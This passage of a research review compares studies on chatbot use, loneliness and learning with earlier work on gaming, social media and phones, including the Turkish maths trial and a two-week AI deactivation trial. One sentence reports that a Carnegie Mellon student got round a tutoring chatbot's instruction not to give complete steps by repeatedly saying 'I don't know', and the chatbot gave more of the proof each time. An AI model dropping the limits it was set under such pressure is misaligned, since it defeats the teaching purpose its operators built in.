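*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the most direct AI counterpart to these panels. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults, with an average age of 40, in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. At each wave they asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26 and 30 percent had done so in each wave, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

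The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. One measure was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The other measure covered social connection more broadly. People who felt less connected also tended to use chatbots more later, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

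Elizabeth Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a sense of being socially connected is part of a person's fairly stable self-image, which a few months of talking to a chatbot would be unlikely to change. A feeling of isolation can change more quickly. This is plausible, but a bad day can also sway the answer to a single question more easily than the score on a longer questionnaire. In addition, a significant link with one measure but not the other doesn't show that the two links differ in strength.

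The researchers also asked about major events such as moving house, a breakup, a new relationship or becoming a parent. None of these predicted an increase in social chatbot use, which makes it less likely that such an event explains why loneliness and chatbot use rose together. Slower troubles, such as worsening depression, could still explain it. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, meaning they did not set out to test one prediction fixed in advance.

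The finding that lonelier people later use chatbots more is the firmer of the two because it appeared with both measures. It supports the idea that people use chatbots to compensate for loneliness. The finding that chatbot use makes people lonelier is based on answers to a single question.

### Vocational students who felt supported by AI

Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, examined whether students who felt supported by a chatbot became more or less lonely. Hu surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times during one semester, about eight weeks apart. All had used an AI chat tool in the three months before the study, on average for 38.5 minutes a day. Hu measured support with a questionnaire about support from people online, reworded to refer to AI. One reworded statement was "When using AI chat tools,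 I feel cared for".

Feeling supported had two opposing links with loneliness:

- Directly, support went with less loneliness later. The coefficient was −0.043 between the first and second waves, which was not significant, and −0.166 between the second and third.
- Through social anxiety, support went with more loneliness. Students who felt more supported were more anxious about dealing with people at the next wave (0.161 and 0.158), and more anxious students were lonelier at the wave after that.

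Multiplying the two steps gives the size of the link through anxiety, which was 0.161 × 0.232, or about 0.04, from the first wave to the third. This is much weaker than the direct link of −0.166, but it appeared throughout the semester, and the direct benefit only in the second half.

Feeling supported by AI was also linked to clearly less loneliness later among students with plenty of support from family and friends (−0.287), but there was no significant link among those with little (−0.023). This resembles the "rich get richer" pattern that Kraut's team found for the internet, except that the students with little support did not get lonelier. It counts against the hope that chatbots will help isolated people most. It also contrasts with the survey of older adults in Guangzhou, in which the gap in loneliness between users and non-users was widest among people with few human contacts.

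Hu suggests that chatting with AI may give students less practice with real people, or that socially anxious students may prefer AI because it is undemanding. He did not measure how often students met other people, so he can't tell which explanation is right. He tried the random-intercept model, but the calculation did not reach a stable solution. His main results therefore come from the older model, in which lasting differences between anxious and confident students can look like effects of AI.

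The size of the direct link between the second and third waves depends heavily on the choice of adjustments. It was −0.091 when he adjusted for little besides earlier scores and −0.165 when he also adjusted for depression and other factors. He recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in, which may make the results look more certain than they are. Some of the depression figures are also hard to reconcile. The average score was almost the same at the second and third waves (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, yet the share of students above the screening threshold reportedly rose from 55 to 73 percent.

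### AI dependence and distress

Other AI panels measure dependence, which is closer to problem use, but they follow anxiety, depression or general distress instead of loneliness.

*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022, when AI in most homes meant a voice assistant such as Siri. Adolescents who were more depressed in the first survey became more dependent on AI by the second (0.104), as did those who were more anxious (0.078). Dependence did not significantly predict later depression or anxiety (0.018 for each).

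Depressed and anxious adolescents became more inclined to use AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone, much the same motives Kardefelt-Winther had found among gamers. Adolescents with those motives became more dependent on AI, while using it for fun or for information did not predict dependence. The motives accounted for only a small part of the link between depression or anxiety and dependence.

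Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence was unnecessary. That conclusion was reasonable for the AI of 2022, but voice assistants that set timers and play songs offer far less companionship than current chatbots. More than a thousand adolescents also dropped out between the waves, and their initial scores for depression, anxiety and dependence differed slightly from those of adolescents who stayed.

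Two recent studies by one team examined current AI and reached conflicting results. The first, *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026), measured AI dependence among 865 students at two Chinese universities in November 2025, self-esteem and grades in February 2026, and distress in May. Students who were more dependent on AI were more distressed six months later (0.284), and an additional link between dependence and distress ran partly through lower self-esteem.

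That coefficient is about three times the average for loneliness and the older media, but the two are not comparable because the team measured distress only once, at the end. Students who were already distressed in November may have been more dependent on AI then and still distressed in May, and the analysis does not adjust for this. The coefficient should therefore be compared with the unadjusted correlations of 0.28 and 0.29 in the meta-analysis, which fell by about two thirds after adjustment.

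Liu, Gu and Shi's other study, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (2026), measured dependence among 1,451 students in January 2026 and anxiety in June. This time there was no significant direct link (−0.030). Dependence was indirectly linked to slightly lower anxiety (−0.077), because more dependent students were slightly less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings. Anxiety is only one part of distress, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. But if dependence on AI reliably made students feel worse, the effect should have appeared in both.

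### How the directions compare

The table lists the adjusted coefficients alongside results from panel studies of AI use that measured both directions. A positive figure means that more of one was associated with more of the other later.

| Technology | From loneliness to later use | From use to later loneliness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, problem use | 0.08 | 0.12 | Fam and Männikkö |
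| Social media, problem use | 0.09 | 0.08 | Fam and Männikkö |
| Smartphones, problem use | 0.13 | 0.08 | Fam and Männikkö |
| Gaming, problem use | 0.09 | 0.10 | Fam and Männikkö |
| Chatbots, social use (emotional isolation) | Positive | Positive | Folk and Dunn |
| Chatbots, social use (lack of social connection) | Positive | Not significant | Folk and Dunn |
| AI in 2022, dependence (depression, not loneliness) | 0.104 | 0.018, not significant | Huang and colleagues |

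AI resembles the older media most closely in the first column. Lonely or depressed people later use AI more, or depend on it more. For depression in 2022, the link was about as strong as the links between loneliness and the older media. Chatbots seem to attract people in difficulty much as games and social media feeds do.

Whether AI use then makes people lonelier is much less certain. For the older media, use predicts later loneliness about as strongly as loneliness predicts later use. For AI, the link from use to later loneliness was positive with one measure and not significant with another, while in Hu's study feeling supported by a chatbot was associated with less loneliness by the end of the semester. These results differ partly because the researchers measured social use or feeling supported, neither of which is the same as problematic use. None of these panels tracks both problematic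 chatbot use and loneliness, so none is fully comparable to the gaming or social media studies.

HomeNet is a fairer comparison for ordinary social use because it also followed people through the early years of a new technology. The harms in HomeNet appeared in the first one to two years and had mostly faded by the third. Folk and Dunn's study lasted one year, so if chatbots followed the same course, a link with isolation at this stage would be unsurprising and might not last.

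There is even less evidence on AI use and social withdrawal. Kraut's team recorded the size of people's social circles and how much families talked. The AI panels include questions about feeling isolated, connected or anxious with others, but no count of the friends people saw or the conversations they had.

### Grades

None of these panel studies of AI use tracks grades over time. The study of 865 students comes closest, but Liu and colleagues asked for each student's grade average only once, three months after measuring AI dependence. More dependent students had slightly higher averages (r = 0.10). Good students may rely on AI more because they worry more about their results, or AI may have raised dependent students' coursework marks. The team would have needed the students' earlier grades to distinguish between these explanations. The sample also included few students with low grades,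 so the study provides little evidence about those who are struggling.

For gaming, Chew's average of −0.17 is a plain correlation, so it can't show whether gamers' grades fell or had been low all along. Since grades tend to be stable, a cross-lagged coefficient could be far smaller. Suppose problem gaming correlates at −0.17 with grades both in the same term and a year later, and grades in the two years correlate at 0.80. Then:

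b = (−0.17 + 0.17 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.17²) = −0.035

On an exam with a standard deviation of ten marks, that is about a third of a mark for each standard deviation of problem gaming. The assumed stability of 0.80 is only an example, but it shows why −0.17 can't be taken as the size of the harm.

Without repeated grades for students who use AI, researchers can't tell whether weak students turn to AI because they are falling behind, or whether students fall behind because they give AI the work that would have taught them. A study that followed the same students over time could separate these explanations, but it would need marks from supervised exams before and after students began to rely on AI, because an overall average can hide a loss of skill.

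## Experiments and natural experiments on learning and grades

Surveys and panel studies struggle to show whether gaming causes students to fail or is a response to failing. Randomised experiments can separate the two, as can natural experiments, in which an event outside students' control, such as a room assignment or a new school rule, changes how much some of them use a technology.

### Roommates, Facebook and phone bans

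Berea College in Kentucky assigned many first-year students to rooms at random, so chance determined whether a student's roommate brought a video game console. *The Causal Effect of Studying on Academic Performance* (Ralph and Todd Stinebrickner, 2008) used this random assignment to study a sample of roughly 200 students. Those whose roommate brought a console studied about 40 minutes less a day than the others, and their first-semester GPA was 0.24 points lower on a four-point scale. They slept and attended class about as much as the others, which suggests that lost study time lowered their grades. If it accounts for the whole difference, an extra hour of study a day raised GPA by about 0.36 points.

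Panle Jia Barwick and colleagues (2024) studied phones in a similar way in *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence*. They matched phone records to grades for three cohorts at a Chinese university that also assigned roommates at random. Two outside events also shifted students' app use: the release of the popular game Genshin Impact and a government limit on gaming by minors. The team estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in app use lowered a student's GPA by 0.36 standard deviations, a much larger effect than the simple correlations for smartphones suggest. Grades fell because heavy users, according to location data, spent less time in study halls and arrived late for lectures or missed them more often.

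The evidence on social media is less direct. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' survey answers before and after it reached each of 775 colleges. Its arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and more students reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The surveys had no usable data on grades. The researchers attributed the harm mainly to social comparison, so lost time may not be the main way Facebook hurt academic work.

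School phone bans instead test whether removing a distraction helps. The largest randomised trial, *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (2025), covered nearly 17,000 students in Indian higher education. Alp Sungu and his colleagues randomly chose which students had to hand in their phones during class. Collecting phones raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, with larger gains among weaker students. On an exam with a standard deviation of ten marks, the overall gain would be less than one mark.

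School phone bans have had mixed results. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose at first as schools enforced a Florida ban, and that test scores improved only in the second year, partly because students skipped school less. Earlier bans in English schools raised test scores by about 0.06 standard deviations, with most of the gains among low achievers, but a Swedish study found no effect. Bans cover only school hours, so they don't stop students from scrolling late at night.

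Apart from the Facebook study, these results all suggest that devices take up time or attention that students would have spent on learning, and that students then do worse at everything that depends on that learning.

### The Turkish maths trial

AI could work the same way, but it could also do harm while students are working on their assignments. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, and the journal PNAS published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial's lessons covered about 15 percent of the maths curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

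The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. One practised without AI. Another had "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem if asked. The third had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give teacher-designed hints and withhold the answer. All three groups then sat an exam on their own, within the same 90-minute session.

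| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with GPT Base did much better in practice than students without AI, but worse on the exam, when they no longer had it. Bastani and colleagues concluded that these students had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. Students who used it gained even more in practice and did about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI.

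Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, converted the 17 percent loss to 0.19 standard deviations. The exam scores had a standard deviation of 0.277 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss was about 0.05, or five marks out of 100. It looks large as a percentage because the average score was low. Five marks is still a substantial loss after one short practice period, and it is hard to explain by anything except the chatbot, since the groups differed only by chance at the start.

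The students who did worse because of GPT Base did not think they had learned less, which makes this kind of harm hard for students to correct on their own.

### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result in their own trial. In spring 2025 they gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half the computer rooms, chosen at random, were allowed to use AI and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. Everyone then took a test without help.

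Students in the AI rooms scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher. On a new test a week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Cheating may explain some of the first gain, because more students in the AI rooms broke the rules during the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted to breaking them reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody reported breaking the rules in the second test.

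The trial also fixed the time available. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. At home, a student who finishes her essay in ten minutes can stop working, and Contractor and Reyes caution that their results don't show what happens in that case.

Results seemed to depend on what students asked ChatGPT to do. Most used it to explain things, and they kept an advantage on the second test. A few had it write the essay for them. Their essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but when they wrote alone a week later, they did slightly worse than that group. This contrast is based on only about seven students, who chose to use AI that way.

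Trials that randomly assign students to different ways of using the same AI provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them students learned more when the researchers steered them away from just collecting answers. In one, on construction engineering, students with a structured set of prompts outperformed those with lecture slides by 0.86 standard deviations, while students who used the same AI without guidance gained almost nothing (0.09). But students learning Esperanto at the University of Nottingham who received written advice pasted in fewer questions and scored no higher.

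Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 trials, excluding their own, in which students took a test without AI. This is good evidence that AI can help students learn, but weaker evidence about how ChatGPT affects students who use it alone for homework, because the average combines results from ordinary chatbots, tutors built for teaching, and lessons that teachers supervised. For instance, it includes the Turkish trial as a combined result for GPT Base and GPT Tutor.

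A meta-analysis of 51 studies reported moderate to large benefits from ChatGPT, but the journal retracted it because of discrepancies in the analysis, according to the National Education Policy Center.

### A term or longer

A single session can't show what a year of AI homework does. A few trials have run for weeks or months, and two of those that Contractor and Reyes describe found clear gains:

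- In Nigeria, 759 secondary school students took part in a trial of English practice with an AI chatbot in sessions led by teachers. Those with the chatbot scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's regular exam at the end of the term.
- In Sierra Leone, researchers randomly chose which of 48 maths classes would use a guided version of Google's Gemini in half their lessons. After eight weeks, pupils in those classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead on a test taken without it.

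In both cases students used the AI in organised classes rather than alone with their homework. These were after-school classes in Nigeria and ordinary maths lessons in Sierra Leone. In two five-week experiments at a Chinese high school, AI gave students hints and feedback on physics homework. The experiments found small gains that could have been due to chance.

University homework is closer to the situation that worries teachers. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 students in a course on mathematical proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. A randomly chosen half got two AI tools after the first midterm exam, and the rest got them after the second. One tool was a chatbot, and the other commented on a proof only after the student had written one.

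While only the first group had the tools, its homework marks were 2.56 points higher. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, the two groups did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that the tools had improved or harmed students' skills. The comparison may understate the effects on both homework and exam marks, because the students who were waiting could still use ChatGPT at home.

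Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about 3 points lower, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores and confidence. Use of the feedback tool was not associated with lower scores. This part of the study was not randomised, and struggling students have more reason to send messages. The chatbot had instructions not to give complete steps, but the logs show one student getting round them by answering its guiding questions with "I don't know" and then demanding the answer. The chatbot supplied more of the proof each time.

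The Turkish, Middlebury and Carnegie Mellon trials all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much less capable than current models. A better model is a better tutor, but it also gives students fewer mistakes to catch and less reason to do any of the work themselves.

### Word problems and graph problems

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used a natural experiment in ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. Some ALEKS problems are plain text, which students can paste into a chatbot. Others require students to read a graph and draw on it inside the platform, which until recently was much harder to get a chatbot to do. If AI has changed how students work, their work on the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

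Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent compared with graph problems. It fell by 31 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students, but did not fall among fifth graders, who have less freedom to use AI. The time students took on placement tests that colleges supervised did not change.

The researchers then measured how accurately students answered placement test questions, which the platform had assigned at random. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent in supervised tests and rose by 85 percent in unsupervised tests. Weaker schooling after the pandemic could explain the fall on its own, but not together with the rise.

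Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so a student who gets 80 percent right has odds of 4 to 1. The estimated cut of a quarter would lower those odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent right. A column republished as FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* equates the same estimate with a drop from about 80 percent to about 60 percent, which would cut the odds by well over half. The drop to 75 percent follows from the model, but even that is uncertain, since the margin of error runs from a 2 percent fall in the odds to a 44 percent fall.

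Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI. They also measured study time and test results in different groups of students, so they can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although the finding doesn't make the product look good. The pattern is still difficult to explain without AI, and it matches the Turkish result, where students gave better answers when they had help and worse ones when they didn't.

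### Thirty months in a Chinese county

The longest study reports by far the largest harm. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80 percent had used it by then. The researchers compared each user's marks before and after the month of first use with the marks of students who had never used it.

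Within about six months of starting to use AI, students scored 18 percent higher on homework and finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but they scored 20 percent lower in monthly exams without AI. Among the few who had used AI for two years or more, marks were 18 percent lower in the college entrance exam and 24 percent lower in the high school entrance exam. The team argues that short studies therefore underestimate the long-run damage. A meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, but such interventions rarely last close to two years.

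The losses were greatest among students who appeared to hand their homework over to AI. After more than five months of AI use, 81 percent of users finished assignments faster than almost any student without AI. Users who still spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam marks. The reduction in homework time was only 5 or 6 percent of the hours these students spent learning each week, so it can't explain much of the losses by itself. The students lost practice, as the cognitive offloading explanation predicts.

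The direction of these results is believable, but their size is doubtful. Marks fell by 1.4 standard deviations in China and 0.19 in Turkey, although Strömberg and colleagues call the two results comparable and the percentage falls are similar (20 and 17 percent). A fall of 1.4 standard deviations would put an average student below about 92 percent of her peers. Part of the gap arises because the Chinese figure averages marks over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread between students, so the same change in marks equals more standard deviations. But the fall in China for maths alone is still 0.84 standard deviations, more than four times the Turkish one.

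Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and a student may start using it just as she gives up on school. The researchers reply that only five students who were not using AI saw their marks drop by 20 percent within six months. That makes an ordinary slump an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that AI caused the whole fall.

The starting dates are also a problem because students reported them from memory or from the date on an account. One group said it had started in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. The analysis gives this group an exam loss of about 25 percent by early 2023, when hardly any chatbot available in China could have done its homework. Either the dates are wrong or something other than chatbot use lowered these students' scores. Until someone repeats the study using records of students' AI use, the Turkish trial and ALEKS are safer guides to how much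 students lose.

### How a course grade can hide the loss

Suppose a student would get 70 for homework and 70 in a supervised exam if she worked without AI, and the course counts each for half. She starts giving her homework to a chatbot, and her marks change by the percentages in the Chinese study. Those percentages may be too large, but they make the arithmetic easy to see. Her homework mark rises by 18 percent to 82.6, and her exam mark falls by 20 percent to 56:

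course mark = 0.5 × 82.6 + 0.5 × 56 = 69.3

Her exam mark has dropped by 14 points but her course mark by less than one, so a parent who looks only at the course mark would see nothing wrong.

The result depends on how much homework counts. The table compares her with a classmate who also started at 70 and 70 but lost five marks on both because a game took up study time.

| Share of the course mark from homework | Neither AI nor gaming | Homework done by AI | Study time lost to gaming |
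|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 64.0 | 65 |
| 50% | 70 | 69.3 | 65 |
| 70% | 70 | 74.6 | 65 |

Gaming lowers the mark under every grading rule, so GPA reflects the harm from a roommate's game console. AI can lower the mark, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on the homework weight the teacher set before the course began. In this example, AI raises the student's mark if homework counts for more than about 53 percent of it.

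This weakens any GPA comparison between the two, including setting the negative correlation for gaming beside the slightly positive one for AI dependence in the panel of 865 Chinese students. High homework marks may even become a warning sign. Among the Chinese county's AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest marks did worst in exams.

Gains on assisted work do not always come with lower exam marks. At Carnegie Mellon, homework marks rose and exam marks stayed about the same, and at Middlebury both rose.

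### Ordinary use and excessive use

All the AI trials changed whether students could use AI or how it responded. None made students use it compulsively or singled out those who had tried and failed to cut down. The Turkish students could not have been addicted to GPT Base in any meaningful sense, since they had it only during set practice periods. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* calls for more experiments to clarify the causes and effects of problematic AI use.

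The claim that AI addiction lowers grades has no experimental support so far. Experiments on the older media don't test the effects of addiction either, because a roommate's console, a popular new game and a phone ban all change how much ordinary students play or scroll.

The closest evidence on heavy AI use comes from the Chinese study, in which exam scores fell 5 percent among students who used AI for an hour a week or less and 30 percent among those who used it for five hours or more. But the students chose their own hours, so heavier use may not have caused the larger drop. Five hours a week is also only about 43 minutes a day, which few people would consider excessive for gaming.

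The Turkish trial shows that students can learn less without craving or loss of control, so neither an addiction scale nor a count of hours would reliably identify those at risk.

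## Experiments that take social media or AI away

Researchers have run the same kind of experiment on social media and AI, so the experiments allow a more direct comparison than the surveys do. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to give up a service for a set time and compare them with users who keep it or give it up only briefly. Restriction trials work the same way but limit use instead of stopping it, for example to 30 minutes a day.

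### Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time both watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. Their wellbeing improved, and they used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

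Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, repeated the design on a much larger scale before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. They offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups took a break, they were less likely to differ in what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

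Leaving Facebook improved people's mood by 0.060 standard deviations, based on how often they felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was no longer significant after the team adjusted for the many other outcomes it had tested. The average of the two gains is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Heavier users did not benefit significantly more than lighter ones. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111), but the team had not planned that comparison.

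Allcott's team did not ask about loneliness in the second experiment, but it tracked some participants' phones. People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, yet their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram moved all of the 20 minutes they saved to other apps. Having more time for friends is therefore unlikely to explain why their mood improved, since they gained little or no time away from their phones. Allcott and colleagues think it improved because using Facebook or Instagram is a different experience from using other apps. Social comparison would fit that explanation, but they did not measure it.

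They also analysed their data as if there had been no experiment, by comparing heavy users with light ones and by following the same people over time. Both methods gave misleading estimates, some in the wrong direction. Most surveys and panel studies of AI use rely on the same methods and have no experiment to check them against.

### Smaller trials

Most other trials of social media breaks have had far fewer participants, many of them students. The newest meta-analysis, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, combined 35 trials with 7,160 participants. Cutting back improved depressive symptoms by 0.22 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.19 and wellbeing by 0.36, though results varied widely between trials. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, found a similar improvement in depression of 0.25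 across ten trials. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, found a gain in wellbeing of 0.17 and called this only weak support for restricting use.

Another meta-analysis, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), covered people who gave up social media completely. Their good moods, bad moods and life satisfaction did not change significantly, and longer breaks worked no better than short ones, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. Burnell's team found no consistent difference between types of restriction, which is a reason not to conclude that cutting back works and quitting does not.

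The large experiment on Facebook and Instagram is probably the best evidence of the effect on mood in adults, and its estimates are among the smallest. One reason may be that its control group also took a break, so both groups had reason to expect an improvement. In the trials in the June 2026 preprint, the comparison group did not cut back, so only the people who did had reason to expect one.

### Loneliness after a social media break

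Fewer trials have measured loneliness, and their results conflict. *Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) combined five trials and found that people who reduced their social media use were 0.24 standard deviations less lonely. The margin of error ran from 0.50 less lonely to 0.02 more lonely, so the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper also found no effect on how socially connected people felt.

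Individual trials point both ways:

- Students who limited social media to 30 minutes a day for three weeks became less lonely and less depressed than a control group, in a 2018 experiment by Hunt and colleagues that *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* describes.
- A limit of one hour a day reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*.
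- Giving up social media for up to four weeks had no effect on daily loneliness in a trial cited in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*.
- People became lonelier during a break in a trial by Vally and D'Souza, cited in *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being*.

Some of the disagreement may come from who took part, because people who are not lonely to begin with have little room to improve. Some of it comes from people ignoring the limit. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four recent studies that asked young adults who had been using social media for nearly three hours a day to limit it to around 30 minutes. The studies found no meaningful improvement in wellbeing. The association's *Student Notebook* reports that in the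 fourth study, only 1.7 percent kept to the limit every day and more than half never did. These studies show that asking people to cut back rarely works, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if people did.

A break from social media can also reduce people's contact with friends, since it is one of the ways they keep in touch. In *Social media reduction and friendship outcomes in youth*, young people who cut their use by at least 30 minutes a day for two weeks reported slightly more and better friendships, but those who cut it to under 30 minutes a day did not. Participants chose how far to cut back, so existing differences between them may explain this result.

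Gaming has no equivalent body of trials. The closest gaming experiments concern grades, such as the study of students whose randomly assigned roommates brought consoles. For social media, one trial limited people to ten minutes a day for nine weeks and found no effect on academic success. This section therefore compares AI only with social media, mainly on mood, loneliness and social contact.

### Two weeks without AI

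*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Facebook design to AI assistants. The researchers, including Robert Kraut, who led HomeNet, studied 625 Americans between May and July 2026. All the participants used ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day.

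A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent during the break, including those sent from a phone. People who used a different assistant on a phone could go undetected unless they admitted it. Among those who completed the final survey, 81 percent of the 14-day group and 92 percent of the one-day group had kept to their break.

Most participants did not use ChatGPT for company. About 84 percent used it most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

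The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of people dealt with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
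| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. According to the abstract, the break significantly increased time spent socialising, but the average difference over the two weeks could have been due to chance. The gap between the groups did grow significantly, by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over the fortnight.

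People without AI did not work significantly longer hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out that the researchers did not establish whether the amount or quality of participants' work changed, so this result doesn't show that people managed equally well without AI.

Two weeks after the break, 442 people answered a follow-up survey. Those who had gone without AI for 14 days were still less lonely than the others, and also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. The loneliness figure was larger at follow-up, at 0.16, but this doesn't show that the benefit grew, because fewer people answered and the team analysed the follow-up differently.

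### Asking people for help again

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people ask AI for help instead of asking each other, and so miss the conversations that come with asking. Without ChatGPT, for example, someone who wants a recipe might call her mother. This would explain how an assistant used only for practical tasks could make people lonelier.

Asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7 percent of the 14-day group (only about 20 people) mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they had sought more interaction in general (18.8 percent), had more free time or fewer distractions (9.2 percent), or felt more present in conversations (8.5 percent). About 42 percent reported little or no change. Because the question was open-ended, more people may have asked others for help without mentioning it, but the answers support several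 explanations, including that AI use had simply taken up time.

The team also tested whether changes in social life one week into the break could account for lower loneliness at the end. In separate analyses, time spent socialising accounted for a reduction of 0.025 standard deviations, and satisfaction with social interactions for 0.054. This evidence is only partly experimental, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI but not to see more of their friends. People who were already becoming less lonely may have gone out more.

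People with older ChatGPT accounts had larger falls in loneliness, but the time they spent on ChatGPT each day did not predict the benefit. This fits the idea that the harm comes from asking other people for help less often, which minutes of use don't measure. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may have lost the habit of asking anyone else. But the researchers could not randomly assign account age, and early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs, age or friendships. Participants also estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could hide a real link between daily use and the benefit.

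### How reliable the AI result is

#### Size and choice of analysis

Zhao's team recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one it found. Small trials tend to overestimate small effects when their results are significant. Judging by the reported p-value, the difference in loneliness had to be at least about 0.09 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate would have been at least three quarters larger than that.

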